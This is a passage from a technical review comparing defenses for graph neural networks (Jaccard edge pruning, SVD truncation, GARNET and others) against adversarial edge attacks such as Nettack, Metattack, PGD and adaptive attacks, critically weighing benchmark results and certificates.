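| Cora-ML (2,810-node component) | 2,810 | 32 MB | 0.3 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 47 MB |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

Deng and colleagues could not run SVD truncation on either ogbn graph because their largest graphics card had 48 GB of memory. On PubMed, truncation worked with a GCN but ran out of memory with GPRGNN, a network that averages over neighbours in more steps. One dense PubMed matrix would fit on any of their cards, so the intermediate copies kept during training presumably filled the memory.

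In principle, a GCN can avoid storing the dense matrix. It needs only the product of the adjacency matrix with the features, which it can compute from right to left as $U_r(\Sigma_r(V_r^\top X))$. At rank 50, the two sets of singular vectors for ogbn-arxiv take up about 68 MB. This would solve the memory problem but not change the accuracy, because the network would still use the same low-rank graph.

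### Sparse replies to truncation

GARNET, the defense that Deng and colleagues propose, tries to solve both problems by using the leading components only as clues to where the edges of a new, sparse graph should be:

1. Compute the $r$ smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, together with their eigenvectors $v_i$. These correspond to the largest eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix.
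2. Give each node a list of $r$ numbers, its entries in the vectors $\sqrt{|1-\lambda_i|}\,v_i$.
3. Link each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar lists. Deng and colleagues use $k$ = 30 or 50 and a fast approximate search.
4. Delete the links that contribute least to a statistical model of the graph. In a simplified version, these are the links between nodes whose lists are too far apart.
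5. Train the network on the remaining links.

If the $r$ leading eigenvalues of the normalised matrix are all non-negative, the dot product of two nodes' lists equals the weight that truncation would assign to that pair. GARNET therefore uses much the same information as truncation, but it only turns the closest pairs into edges, so its graph can have a much higher rank than $r$. With $r$ = 500, the lists for ogbn-arxiv take up about 340 MB, compared with 115 GB for the dense matrix.

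On the clean Cora graph, a plain GCN reached 81.35 percent test accuracy, compared with 79.64 with GARNET and 73.86 with truncation at rank 50. GARNET also lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on PubMed, so its new graph is still somewhat worse than the original. After Metattack had changed 20 percent of Cora's edges, GARNET scored 73.89 percent and truncation 62.44. The gap between the two methods on clean data was larger on Chameleon, where truncation lowered GPRGNN's accuracy from 61.36 to 47.29 percent and GARNET kept it at 61.11. Deng and colleagues attribute truncation's loss to the negative edge weights it creates.

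GARNET also ran on both large graphs. Its clean accuracy was 69.91 percent on ogbn-arxiv, 0.8 points below the plain GCN, and 76.05 percent on ogbn-products, slightly above the plain GCN. GARNET took 40 minutes in total on ogbn-arxiv and 4 hours on ogbn-products, while GNNGuard took more than 2 hours and more than 11 hours, respectively.

ELR-GNN, by Alchihabi and colleagues, is closer to truncation. It computes the $d$ largest singular values $S_d$ and their vectors $U_d$, rebuilds the adjacency matrix as $U_dS_dU_d^\top$ and deletes entries below a threshold. It then keeps the singular values fixed and trains the vectors together with the network, with a penalty for moving too far from the input graph. ELR-GNN took 119 seconds in total on Cora, less than twice as long as GCN-SVD.

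The rebuilding formula treats the left and right singular vectors of a symmetric matrix as identical, but they have opposite signs where the eigenvalue is negative. For a star with a hub and 25 neighbours, the formula would delete every real edge and link the neighbours to one another with a weight of 0.2. Training adjusts the vectors, which can repair some of this error. On the clean graphs, ELR-GNN was about as accurate as a plain GCN on PolBlogs and 1.5 points better on CiteSeer. On Cora it reached 80.7 percent, almost the same as GCN-SVD's 80.6 and nearly 3 points below the plain GCN.

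## Independent tests with other attacks that do not know the defense

An attacker who does not know about Jaccard pruning or SVD truncation may use an attack other than Nettack. Many are freely available, and most need only a surrogate model. Researchers call such an attacker gray-box. If the filters only counter patterns specific to Nettack, they should help less against other attacks. The Pro-GNN experiments test this only partly. Both filters usually raised accuracy after Metattack, but Metattack resembles Nettack in its greedy search and its tendency to link dissimilar nodes.

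### PGD and an attack without a model

In the doctoral thesis *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) tested both filters against three global attacks, each with a budget of 10 percent of the edges. Metattack and PGD follow the gradients of a surrogate model. DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") uses no model. It deletes random edges between nodes of the same class and adds random edges between nodes of different classes.

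These experiments are probably older than the thesis. They appear in a chapter on GCORN, which *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and Lutzeyer, 2024) had already introduced. GCORN is a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal so that small changes to the input have less effect on the output. The filters are baselines for this competing defense, so their settings may have received less attention than GCORN's.

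The table gives test accuracy in percent after each attack.

| Attack | Graph | Undefended GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | Cora | 73.0 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| Metattack | CiteSeer | 63.2 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Metattack | PubMed | 60.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Metattack | Cora-ML | 73.1 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| PGD | Cora | 76.7 | 78.3 | 71.6 |
| PGD | CiteSeer | 67.8 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| PGD | PubMed | 75.3 | 73.8 | 81.9 |
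| PGD | Cora-ML | 76.9 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| DICE | Cora | 74.9 | 76.9 | 72.2 |
| DICE | CiteSeer | 64.1 | 66.0 | 62.6 |
| DICE | PubMed | 79.4 | 78.3 | 76.6 |
| DICE | Cora-ML | 78.3 | 77.5 | 58.7 |

Jaccard pruning helped on all four graphs after Metattack, by 2 to 6 points. After PGD and DICE, it helped on Cora and CiteSeer by 2 to 3 points but hurt on PubMed and Cora-ML by 1 to 2 points.

Truncation did worse, beating the undefended GCN in only four of the twelve comparisons. Three of those four were after Metattack, and the lead on Cora was within the noise. After PGD, truncation was 5.1 points behind on Cora and 7.5 behind on CiteSeer.

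The loss of genuine edges is enough to explain why GCN-SVD fell behind, so its result doesn't necessarily mean that PGD's edges got through the filter. In another experiment in the same chapter, an undefended GCN reached 79.2 percent on the unattacked Cora graph, so PGD had lowered its accuracy by only about 2.5 points and DICE by about 4. That left little damage to repair, and truncation also weakens genuine edges. Zhang and Ma had found that truncation lowered accuracy by 16 points on clean Cora with 20 labelled papers per topic, the kind of split that Abbahaddou used. DICE also deletes genuine edges, which neither filter can restore. The thesis doesn't list the clean accuracy of the filtered networks next to these results, so it is hard to separate the accuracy lost to filtering from the accuracy lost to the attack.

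I would put little weight on the two large gains for truncation on PubMed. GCN-SVD scored about 82 percent there after Metattack and PGD, but in another chapter of the thesis an ordinary two-layer GCN reached only 79.5 percent without any attack. It would be odd if attacking and then truncating a graph made it easier to classify. GCN-SVD also did worse after DICE, at 76.6 percent, although DICE barely hurt the undefended network. Some of the PubMed figures may come from a split with many more labelled papers, which could explain these discrepancies. In the Pro-GNN experiments, which labelled 10 percent of the nodes for training, GCN-SVD scored 83.3 percent at the same Metattack budget.

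Abbahaddou also combined Metattack's edges with random noise added to every feature. Neither change is adapted to a filter, but the noise damages the features that Jaccard pruning compares. On Cora-ML, GCN-Jaccard scored 32.2 percent, compared with 63.3 for the undefended GCN. GNNGuard, which also compares features, scored the same 32.2 ± 1.5. Either the noise left both methods with almost no useful edges, or a figure was copied into the wrong column. On the other three graphs GCN-Jaccard matched the undefended GCN or beat it by 2 to 3 points, so the drop may be specific to Cora-ML.

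### Better training nodes

The original tests chose the labelled papers at random, but a defender can sometimes choose which papers to label. In *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020) tested whether choosing them carefully makes a GCN harder to attack, and whether the two filters add further protection. Their test of the filters is independent, but it uses an existing attack, Nettack.

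The 10 percent of nodes used for training were chosen in two ways. The first takes the nodes with the highest degree in each class. The second builds the set greedily, each time adding the node with the most neighbours among the nodes that so far have the fewest labelled neighbours, so that most unlabelled nodes end up next to a labelled one.

Miller and colleagues measured how many changes, up to 50, the attacker needed to get a given share of targets misclassified. When Nettack could change only edges of the target's neighbours, it needed an average of 3.4 changes on CiteSeer to succeed against half of the targets. The average rose to 10.9 when the training nodes were chosen for their high degree and to 8.7 when they were chosen greedily. On Cora it rose from 5.2 to 10.9 and 9.2, respectively. Labelling three times as many random papers helped less, raising the average to 6.7 on CiteSeer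 and 8.5 on Cora.

Deleting edges between papers with no words in common made the network harder for Nettack to attack, and better-chosen training nodes made it slightly harder still. With the rank-10 SVD filter, better-chosen training nodes usually made the network easier to attack than random ones did. That combination was about as vulnerable as an unfiltered GCN with random training nodes.

Miller and colleagues suggest that high-degree nodes already dominate a low-rank approximation, so labelling them adds little. They also suggest that the filter may remove the local effects that both selection methods depend on. The second explanation fits well with how truncation works, because a labelled neighbour helps a paper only through the edge between them, and truncation nearly erases the edges of papers with few neighbours.

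### Fake papers

In a node-injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes, choosing their features and links, and leaves the existing papers and citations unchanged. This is often more realistic than editing other people's papers. On a social network, for example, opening a new account is easier than changing the friends of an existing one.

A similarity filter is poorly suited to attacks that add new papers, because the attacker writes the new paper's word list and can include words it shares with the target. An attacker who can only add edges between existing papers has to find one that both pulls the target towards the wrong topic and shares enough words with it to pass the filter.

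If the target and the fake paper have 18 words each, a Jaccard threshold of 0.1 requires only four shared words, so the fake paper's other 14 can all come from the wrong topic. If the fake paper links to several targets, it has to share words with each of them, but a common word such as "learning" could count toward the overlap with many of them. The fake paper's low degree also increases its weight in each target's average.

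An attack may pass the Jaccard filter without being designed to. GANI, an injection attack by Fang and colleagues, generates the features of its fake nodes from the statistics of the real ones so that they look ordinary. It samples their number of links from the real degrees and chooses their neighbours with a genetic algorithm. GANI does not take the filter into account, but features that are common among real nodes are also likely to overlap with a target's. Fang and colleagues report that the attack remained strong against defended networks, and GCN-Jaccard was one of those they tested.

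A strict threshold still stops some injected nodes. Raising the threshold helped a great deal in Kohli and Sikdar's test, probably because fake papers with randomly copied words often share one word with a target but seldom two or three. Their attack did not try to match the targets' words, so we can infer little from this result about attacks that do.

### Seven attacks in one benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran by far the largest of these tests, with 453,461 training runs. They used 354,501 of the runs to choose the networks' settings and the rest to attack the networks. They assumed a gray-box attacker, which they consider more realistic.

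They used seven local attacks: Nettack, PGD, a gradient attack called FGA, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and L¹D-RND. PR-BCD works like PGD but considers only a random block of candidate edges at a time, so it can handle large graphs. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target. GOttack picks edges according to the positions that nodes occupy in small recurring patterns of links. L¹D-RND is their own simple baseline.

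Of the two filters, the benchmark includes only Jaccard pruning. The closest relative of GCN-SVD in it is GARNET.

The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified after a single edge change, averaged over the seven attacks. The averages for the undefended GCN are calculated from the rates that Ngo and colleagues list for each attack.

| Graph | Setting | Undefended GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
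|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | evasion | 26.7 | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| Cora | poisoning | 29.4 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| CiteSeer | evasion | 25.4 | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| CiteSeer | poisoning | 29.9 | 26.7 | 4.5 |
| PubMed | evasion | 30.6 | 28.5 | 3.8 |
| PubMed | poisoning | 30.3 | 29.0 | 5.1 |

Jaccard pruning prevented the misclassification of 1 to 6 targets in every hundred. With five changes per target, GCN-Jaccard misclassified 50.9 percent of targets on average, compared with roughly 55 percent for the undefended GCN and 17.6 percent for GNNGuard.

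Wu and colleagues had found that the same kind of filter rescued more than half of their targets. Changing a single edge does less damage and so leaves less to repair, which explains part of the difference but not the small gain at five changes. How Ngo and colleagues chose the filter's settings probably matters more. They compared six configurations and kept the one with the best accuracy on clean validation nodes. This reasonably simulates a defender who has seen no attack, but it favours settings that delete few edges.

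On PubMed, a low Jaccard threshold may delete almost no edges. The dataset's dictionary has only 500 words and every paper is about diabetes, so two papers on different topics will usually have some words in common.

Ngo and colleagues also describe the filter as deleting edges whose similarity exceeds the threshold, which is the reverse of the actual rule. The error is probably in the text rather than the code, since deleting the most similar neighbours should have done worse than using no filter. But they left GCN-Jaccard out of their results on two other graphs because of an implementation error, so its figures deserve more caution than the rest.

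The tuning of the attacked networks also adds uncertainty. When Ngo and colleagues repeated their attacks on undefended networks with fixed settings instead of tuned ones, the misclassification rate rose or fell by 5.2 points on average, about as much as Jaccard pruning gained on Cora.

### Which attacks got through

Nettack was the most effective of the seven attacks against GCN-Jaccard, with an average rank of 1.96, followed by GOttack at 2.40. Its average rank against the undefended GCN was about 2.1, so the filter hardly changed its position. If the filter removed only the kind of edges Nettack typically adds, Nettack should have been one of the weaker attacks against it. With these settings, many of Nettack's edges must have survived.

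L¹D-RND shows a different pattern. It uses no surrogate model or gradients. At each step it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the sampled neighbour whose own neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values.

L¹D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks against both the undefended GCN and GCN-Jaccard. Against GARNET it was the second strongest, with an average rank of 2.47, while FGA fell to second weakest. This is expected from the spectral argument about hubs, since GARNET builds its graph from the leading components. The evidence is indirect, though. L¹D-RND was also the strongest attack against GRAND, a defense that randomly drops node features during training and has no spectral step, so hubs may be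 harmful for other reasons too.

Attacks also transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, was among the strongest attacks on GCNs but lost much of its advantage against networks that combine neighbours differently. GCN-Jaccard is an ordinary GCN trained on a slightly smaller graph, so most of an attack built on an undefended GCN carries over to it, even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter.

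### A perfect score with no edges

A network can get a low rate on this benchmark either by recognising false edges or by ignoring edges altogether, so GNNGuard's low rates are weaker evidence than they seem for comparing features inside the network instead of once beforehand.

For each network, Ngo and colleagues choose the 50 targets from nodes it classifies correctly before the attack, then count how many it misclassifies afterward. Low accuracy on the clean graph therefore does not worsen a defense's score.

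On Chameleon, where linked pages mostly belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge. No attack on the edges could then change any prediction, so its misclassification rate was 0 percent against all seven attacks at every budget. Ngo and colleagues identify this cause and describe GNNGuard as fragile on such graphs despite its perfect score.

The same thing would happen on Cora. In the Pro-GNN experiments, a GCN with no edges reached 62.1 percent accuracy and one with all edges 83.5. The first would score a perfect 0 percent in this benchmark. If an attacker could flip 26.7 percent of the second network's correct predictions, the average rate for one edge in the table above, its accuracy would still be about 61 percent. The two networks would then be about equally accurate under attack, and the one with the perfect score would be 21 points worse whenever nobody attacked. (This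 is only a rough comparison, because the 50 targets aren't a representative sample.)

GNNGuard probably keeps many of the edges in the citation graphs, so its misclassification rates there may reflect real protection. Checking this would require its clean accuracy alongside its misclassification rate, or its accuracy on a fixed set of nodes that includes those it gets wrong before the attack. The accuracies in Abbahaddou's thesis include such nodes, and GNNGuard's advantage there is much smaller. After Metattack on Cora, it scored 74.4 percent, 1.4 points above the undefended GCN and 1.0 point below GCN-Jaccard.

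The benchmark's summary tables are also easy to misread. They show how well the attacks did, so the highest rates are marked as best and the defense in bold is the one that failed most often.

### Where the studies disagree

Results for Jaccard pruning on Cora and CiteSeer are fairly consistent across studies. In the thesis, it raised accuracy on both graphs after all three attacks, by 1.6 to 6.3 points. In the benchmark, it lowered the misclassification rate on both graphs under evasion and poisoning attacks. In the Pro-GNN experiments, it gained 4.8 points on Cora and 2.0 on CiteSeer at the same Metattack budget as in the thesis. Against a gray-box attacker, a gain of a few points is therefore more realistic than the 58 to 75 points in the original tests. Those tests measured only targets that each received a concentrated attack, so the defense had far more damage to undo.

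Results for Jaccard pruning on PubMed differ between studies. It gained 4.5 points after Metattack in the Pro-GNN experiments, which tuned the threshold separately for each level of attack. In the thesis it gained 2.2 points after Metattack and lost 1 to 2 points after the other attacks, and in the benchmark it made almost no difference. It seems hard to find a threshold high enough to matter on PubMed without knowing how much of the graph an attacker has changed.

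Whether truncation helps depends more on the type of attack than on the dataset. It helped when the attack did a lot of damage, as Nettack did in the original tests and Metattack did at higher budgets. When PGD or DICE did only a little damage, truncation usually made the network less accurate than it was with no defense, so it would help a gray-box attacker who used a weak algorithm.

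## Tests in which the attacker knows the defense

Entezari and colleagues attacked their SVD defense in the paper that introduced it. Truncated SVD keeps the leading components of the adjacency matrix, so they altered Nettack's output to affect those components and called the resulting attack LowBlow.

### LowBlow

LowBlow starts from a finished Nettack attack and takes four steps:

1. Subtract the clean adjacency matrix $A$ from the attacked one to get the matrix of changes, $\delta A$.
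2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\delta A$.
3. Replace some of its leading singular values and vectors with those at the same positions in the decomposition of $A$. Entezari and colleagues suggest positions below 100.
4. Rebuild $\delta A$ and add it to $A$.

The feature matrix gets the same treatment. The GCN then trains on both altered matrices, with or without the rank-10 filter. The table gives the fraction of targets the GCN classified correctly.

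| Graph | LowBlow, no filter | LowBlow, rank-10 filter | Nettack, rank-10 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Cora-ML | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| PolBlogs | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The filter still helped, but the filtered GCN now misclassified about two thirds of the targets. LowBlow also reduced the accuracy of t-PINE, the low-rank embedding method that had withstood Nettack on the citation graphs, from 0.74 to 0.55 on CiteSeer and from 0.68 to 0.48 on Cora-ML.

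The construction is an odd model of an attacker. A direct Nettack attack changes only the target's row and column, so $\delta A$ has just two nonzero singular values. If step 3 replaces both, it removes Nettack's edges entirely, and step 4 adds a second copy of the clean graph's strongest patterns. If step 3 starts at the third position, Nettack's edges stay and step 4 still adds the second copy. Doubling both patterns of a star, for example, gives each of its edges a weight of 2, which nobody can achieve by adding or removing citations.

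### The dispute over noticeability

Entezari and colleagues accepted that LowBlow gets past the filter, but argued that a defender would notice it. They compared node degrees before and after the attack, using the same kind of strict power-law test as Nettack, and LowBlow failed. Their plots show that it changed the degrees of only the best-connected nodes.

They then restricted the attack to edges that leave the degree distribution intact and plotted the singular values again. This time the differences were mainly among the small values, as with Nettack. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks are always high-rank and that the filter therefore defends against them. They report no accuracy for the constrained attack, so the claim that the filter works against it rests on the plot. The claim that unnoticeable attacks are always high-rank generalises from one modified algorithm to every attack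 that preserves the degree distribution.

Mujkanovic and colleagues object that LowBlow produces a dense matrix of fractional numbers, which the usual threat model doesn't allow. LowBlow's results are therefore little evidence of what an attacker could do if limited to adding or removing whole edges. Even with this extra freedom, LowBlow did less damage than the attacks Mujkanovic and colleagues later designed within the usual threat model.

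They also regard a degree test, which barely weakened Metattack, as just an additional weak defense.

A defender would also have trouble applying either test. The degree test and the plots of singular values both compare two graphs, but a defender usually has only the graph that may have been attacked. Mujkanovic and colleagues see no clear way to use a suspicious spectrum without the clean graph, or at least a good idea of what its spectrum should look like. A defender who had the clean graph could train on it instead. An older snapshot might help in some applications, but neither side of the dispute tested that.

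### Seven defenses and a tuned baseline

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defenses and chose seven to attack, including Jaccard edge pruning and SVD preprocessing. Before running any experiments, they sorted the defenses into categories and usually chose the most cited one in each. The other five were Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, GRAND, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC. RGCN represents each node's features as a probability distribution and gives less weight to nodes with uncertain features. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

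The same problem had already appeared in image classification, they write. Carlini and Wagner had shown that attackers could easily evade ten methods for detecting manipulated images, and Athalye and colleagues had broken seven of the nine defenses they studied.

The experiments used the largest components of CiteSeer and plain Cora, with five splits of the nodes into 10 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. The attackers knew the defense, the trained weights and the data, and were limited only in the number of edges they could change.

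Many of the defenses did badly with their authors' settings, so the group tuned each one for robustness against the new attacks while keeping its clean accuracy. They also tuned the undefended GCN, which made it clearly more robust than the default one. Part of the advantage that a paper reports for its defense can therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned GCN.

For global attacks they tried budgets of up to 15 percent of the edges. At each budget they kept the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks had produced, which gives a falling curve $c(b)$. They summarise the curve with a measure called RAUC (relative area under the curve):

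$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\bigl(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\bigr)\,db.$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that classifies each paper from its words alone. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the attacked network becomes no better than the MLP, because beyond that a defender would do better to discard the graph. The result is scaled so that the MLP scores 0 percent and a perfect classifier scores 100.

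RAUC combines clean accuracy and resistance to attack. Suppose the MLP has 60 percent accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls linearly from 84 percent to 60 percent at a 10 percent budget has an area of $\tfrac12\times24\times10=120$ before scaling. A network that falls linearly from 80 percent to 60 percent at a 12 percent budget also has an area of 120. The second network resists attack better, but its lower clean accuracy cancels the gain.

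Attacks on single nodes eventually succeed against almost every target, so the group measured them by the ordinary area under the curve over all budgets.

The attacks designed for each defense lowered these scores by 40 percent on average compared with attacks computed on an ordinary GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85 percent of the comparisons.

### GCN-SVD

GCN-SVD did far worse than any other defense in the study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, who left it out of one figure because its curve would have made the others unreadable. On Cora, its accuracy was already below 24 percent at a budget of 2 percent, or about 100 edges. A GCN with no edges reached 62 percent in the Pro-GNN experiments, so ignoring the citations would have worked much better. At a budget of 5 percent, or 253 edges, an evasion attack reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to 9 percent, below the roughly 14 percent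 expected from guessing at random among the seven topics.

The attack favours edges that survive truncation, and these mostly lead to high-degree nodes, as expected from the spectral argument for a low-rank filter. With these edges, even the simplest attack in the study worked against GCN-SVD. That attack computes one gradient and flips all its edges at once, and it was weak against every other defense.

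A test that only uses attacks on other models can miss this weakness completely. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) reports the accuracy of both filters on the real Cora-ML graph after four attacks computed on an undefended GCN, each with a budget of 10 percent:

| Attack | Undefended GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 81.8% | 78.1% |
| FGSM | 64.1% | 66.1% | 75.1% |
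| GR-BCD | 62.2% | 66.4% | 75.5% |
| PGD | 66.2% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| PR-BCD | 64.5% | 66.7% | 72.4% |

GCN-SVD is clearly the better filter in this test, losing only 3 to 6 points of accuracy to an attack on a tenth of the edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a different graph, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. But no difference between two citation graphs would explain why accuracy stays above 70 percent at a 10 percent budget in this test and falls below 24 percent at a 2 percent budget in theirs.

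Testing against more kinds of attack doesn't solve the problem either. Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from all their attacks as a quick check for new defenses, but they warn that GCN-SVD would partly pass if it were new and tested on the graphs made for the other defenses.

### GCN-Jaccard

The attack on GCN-Jaccard is the same as the attack on an ordinary GCN, except that it avoids edges the filter would delete. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a first working version in about half an hour, compared with three days for the attack on GCN-SVD.

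"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" plots the results for GCN-Jaccard without listing the numbers. It reports that almost half of the seven defenses it tested did worse than a carefully tuned ordinary GCN against global attacks, and that most of the others were neither meaningfully better nor worse. It names only GRAND and the median-based defense as keeping some of their advantage in some settings. GCN-Jaccard is therefore at best about as robust as the tuned GCN.

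Jaccard pruning fails much less severely than GCN-SVD because it deletes some edges and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker who adds only edges that the filter permits is therefore attacking an ordinary GCN on a graph with slightly fewer edges. In GCN-SVD, truncation can strengthen false links to hubs while weakening genuine citations, which gives the attacker an advantage they wouldn't have against the undefended network.

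The same group tested the idea on the much larger ogbn-arxiv graph with Cosine-GCN, which uses cosine similarity because the graph's features are numeric. They attacked it with PR-BCD, in blocks of a million candidate edges. Cosine-GCN did somewhat better than the GCN against an attack that ignored the filter, but slightly worse against one that took it into account. These results come from one run with one random seed, so the small deficit may be noise.

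### How many edges the Jaccard filter permits

The filter restricts an attacker so little because, by a rough count, the attacker needs only a tiny fraction of the available pairs. The 2,485 papers in Cora's largest component form $2485\times2484/2\approx3.1$ million pairs, and a budget of 5 percent of the edges allows 253 changes. The filter would have to rule out nearly all the useful pairs to restrict the attacker much.

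Assume that every paper contains 18 of the 1,433 words and that each word is equally likely. The probability that two papers have no word in common is then

$$\prod_{i=0}^{17}\frac{1415-i}{1433-i}\approx0.795,$$

so about a fifth of all pairs share at least one word by chance. At a threshold of 0, the filter would permit an edge between any of these 630,000 pairs. If the topics were equally large, six in seven of those pairs would join papers on different topics. That leaves about 2,000 permitted cross-topic pairs for every edge in the budget. A single target would have more than 400 such papers to link to.

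The same assumption gives the number of permitted pairs at higher thresholds:

| Threshold | Shared words needed | Share of pairs permitted | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 630,000 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 2.0% | 62,000 |
| 0.06 | 3 | 0.12% | 3,700 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.005% | 150 |

These numbers are too low for a real collection, because some words are much more common than others and papers on related subjects share vocabulary. The error grows towards the bottom of the table. Still, a strict threshold clearly narrows the attacker's choice.

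Mujkanovic and colleagues don't report a test of strict Jaccard thresholds, but their results for GNNGuard are relevant because it ignores edges whose endpoints have a cosine similarity below 0.1. In the network's first layer, two papers with 18 words each must share at least two words to keep their edge, as they would under a Jaccard threshold of 0.03. The successful attacks on GNNGuard linked papers with very similar features, and GNNGuard isn't among the defenses that kept an advantage. The comparison with Jaccard pruning is loose because GNNGuard's later layers compare the network's intermediate features instead of words.

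### Which regularities were artifacts

The early attacks added edges between papers that were on different topics and had few words in common, and these edges mostly affected small singular values. The attacks by Mujkanovic and colleagues make it possible to check which of these patterns an attacker can avoid, because the group measured the properties of the node pairs changed by the strongest attacks on each defense.

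The strongest attacks still mostly inserted edges, whatever the defense, though deletions were more common in attacks on single targets and in attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC.

The attacks on GCN-Jaccard chose node pairs with at least some word overlap, because the filter would have removed edges between nodes with none. The proportion of changed pairs in the same class was the same as in attacks on the undefended GCN, so the filter hadn't forced the attacker to give up edges between classes. Low word overlap was therefore an artifact of attacks designed without knowledge of the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that Jaccard similarity is a poor way to detect edges between classes.

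In the attacks on GCN-SVD, a larger share of the changed pairs had the same topic. Truncation apparently blocked some cross-topic edges, but the attacker made up for this by linking to hubs.

The link between attacks and small singular values is even weaker. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the spectrum of the adjacency matrix before and after global attacks with a budget of 7.5 percent. As expected, attacks designed for GCN-SVD changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on a GCN did. But some of the effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large singular values, although they weren't designed to evade SVD. So Entezari and colleagues' finding that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values doesn't hold for all strong attacks, even on the model that Nettack was designed for.

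Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion by theory, in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They studied the normalised adjacency matrix, whose eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and asked how much one added edge changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $x$ and $y$ are the entries of its eigenvector at the two ends of the new edge, their formula is

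$$\Delta\lambda = 2xy-\lambda\,(x^2+y^2).$$

For an eigenvalue close to 1, which belongs to a leading component, this is approximately $-(x-y)^2$, and for one close to −1 it is approximately $(x+y)^2$. An edge therefore hardly affects a leading component if its two nodes have similar entries in that eigenvector, but affects it a good deal if the entries are very different, as they often are for nodes in different communities. Chang and colleagues derive the conditions under which leading components are more stable than the others, and call the justification for GCN-SVD inaccurate because edges that don't meet those conditions can disturb the leading components.

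The proof assumes that all the eigenvectors are non-negative, which is impossible for a graph with edges. Two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no node has a nonzero entry in both, so a full set of them would put each node in its own component. The formula doesn't need this assumption, because first-order perturbation theory gives the same expression for suitably scaled eigenvectors. A more serious limitation is that the formula describes how far eigenvalues move, not how many papers the GCN then misclassifies, so it supports the experiments but can't replace them.

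### Certificates

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a guarantee that no change within a given limit can alter a prediction, whichever edges the attacker picks. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, computed certificates for both filters with a method called randomized smoothing:

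1. Run the trained network on 10,000 random variants of the graph. Each variant drops every existing edge with probability 0.4 and adds every missing one with probability 0.001.
2. For each paper, take the topic that the network predicts most often.
3. If that topic wins by a large enough margin, a statistical argument guarantees that it would still win after any set of up to $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions.

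The table gives the average number of additions or deletions that a prediction provably withstands, counting misclassified papers as zero. GCN-Jaccard used a threshold of 0.01 and GCN-SVD a rank of 50. Cora-ML here means the actual Cora-ML dataset, which has 2,810 papers.

| Graph | Network | Added edges | Deleted edges | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 0.21 | 4.42 | 82.3% |
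| Cora-ML | GCN-Jaccard | 0.01 | 4.39 | 77.5% |
| Cora-ML | GCN-SVD | 0.08 | 2.39 | 77.2% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 0.11 | 3.88 | 71.0% |
| CiteSeer | GCN-Jaccard | 0.04 | 3.96 | 71.1% |
| CiteSeer | GCN-SVD | 0.00 | 2.12 | 63.9% |

Both filters weakened the guarantee against added edges, which most attacks use. GCN-SVD also had much weaker guarantees against deletions. The best version of the group's own defense, which gives outlying neighbours less weight, withstood 0.66 additions on Cora-ML, so the method can give a more robust network a stronger guarantee.

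Geisler and colleagues also attacked the same networks with Nettack perturbations computed on an undefended GCN. On Cora-ML, the attack failed against 64 percent of targets with GCN-SVD, 26 percent with GCN-Jaccard and 18 percent with the plain GCN. GCN-SVD therefore did best against Nettack, although it had a weaker guarantee than the plain GCN.

The certificates apply only to the majority vote over the random variants, not to the network that a defender would normally run. The variants are also very noisy. On Cora-ML, each one keeps about 4,800 of the 7,981 genuine edges and gains about 3,900 random ones. A filter may work much better on a lightly altered graph than on one in which nearly half the edges are random. A low certificate also doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, though Mujkanovic and colleagues did find successful attacks on GCN-SVD.

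### What the attackers were allowed to know

These attacks assume a white-box attacker, meaning one with full access to the trained network. Ngo and colleagues, who preferred a gray-box attacker, left attacks designed for a particular defense out of their benchmark. They did run PR-BCD both directly on the defended networks and on a surrogate, and found only marginal differences between the two versions.

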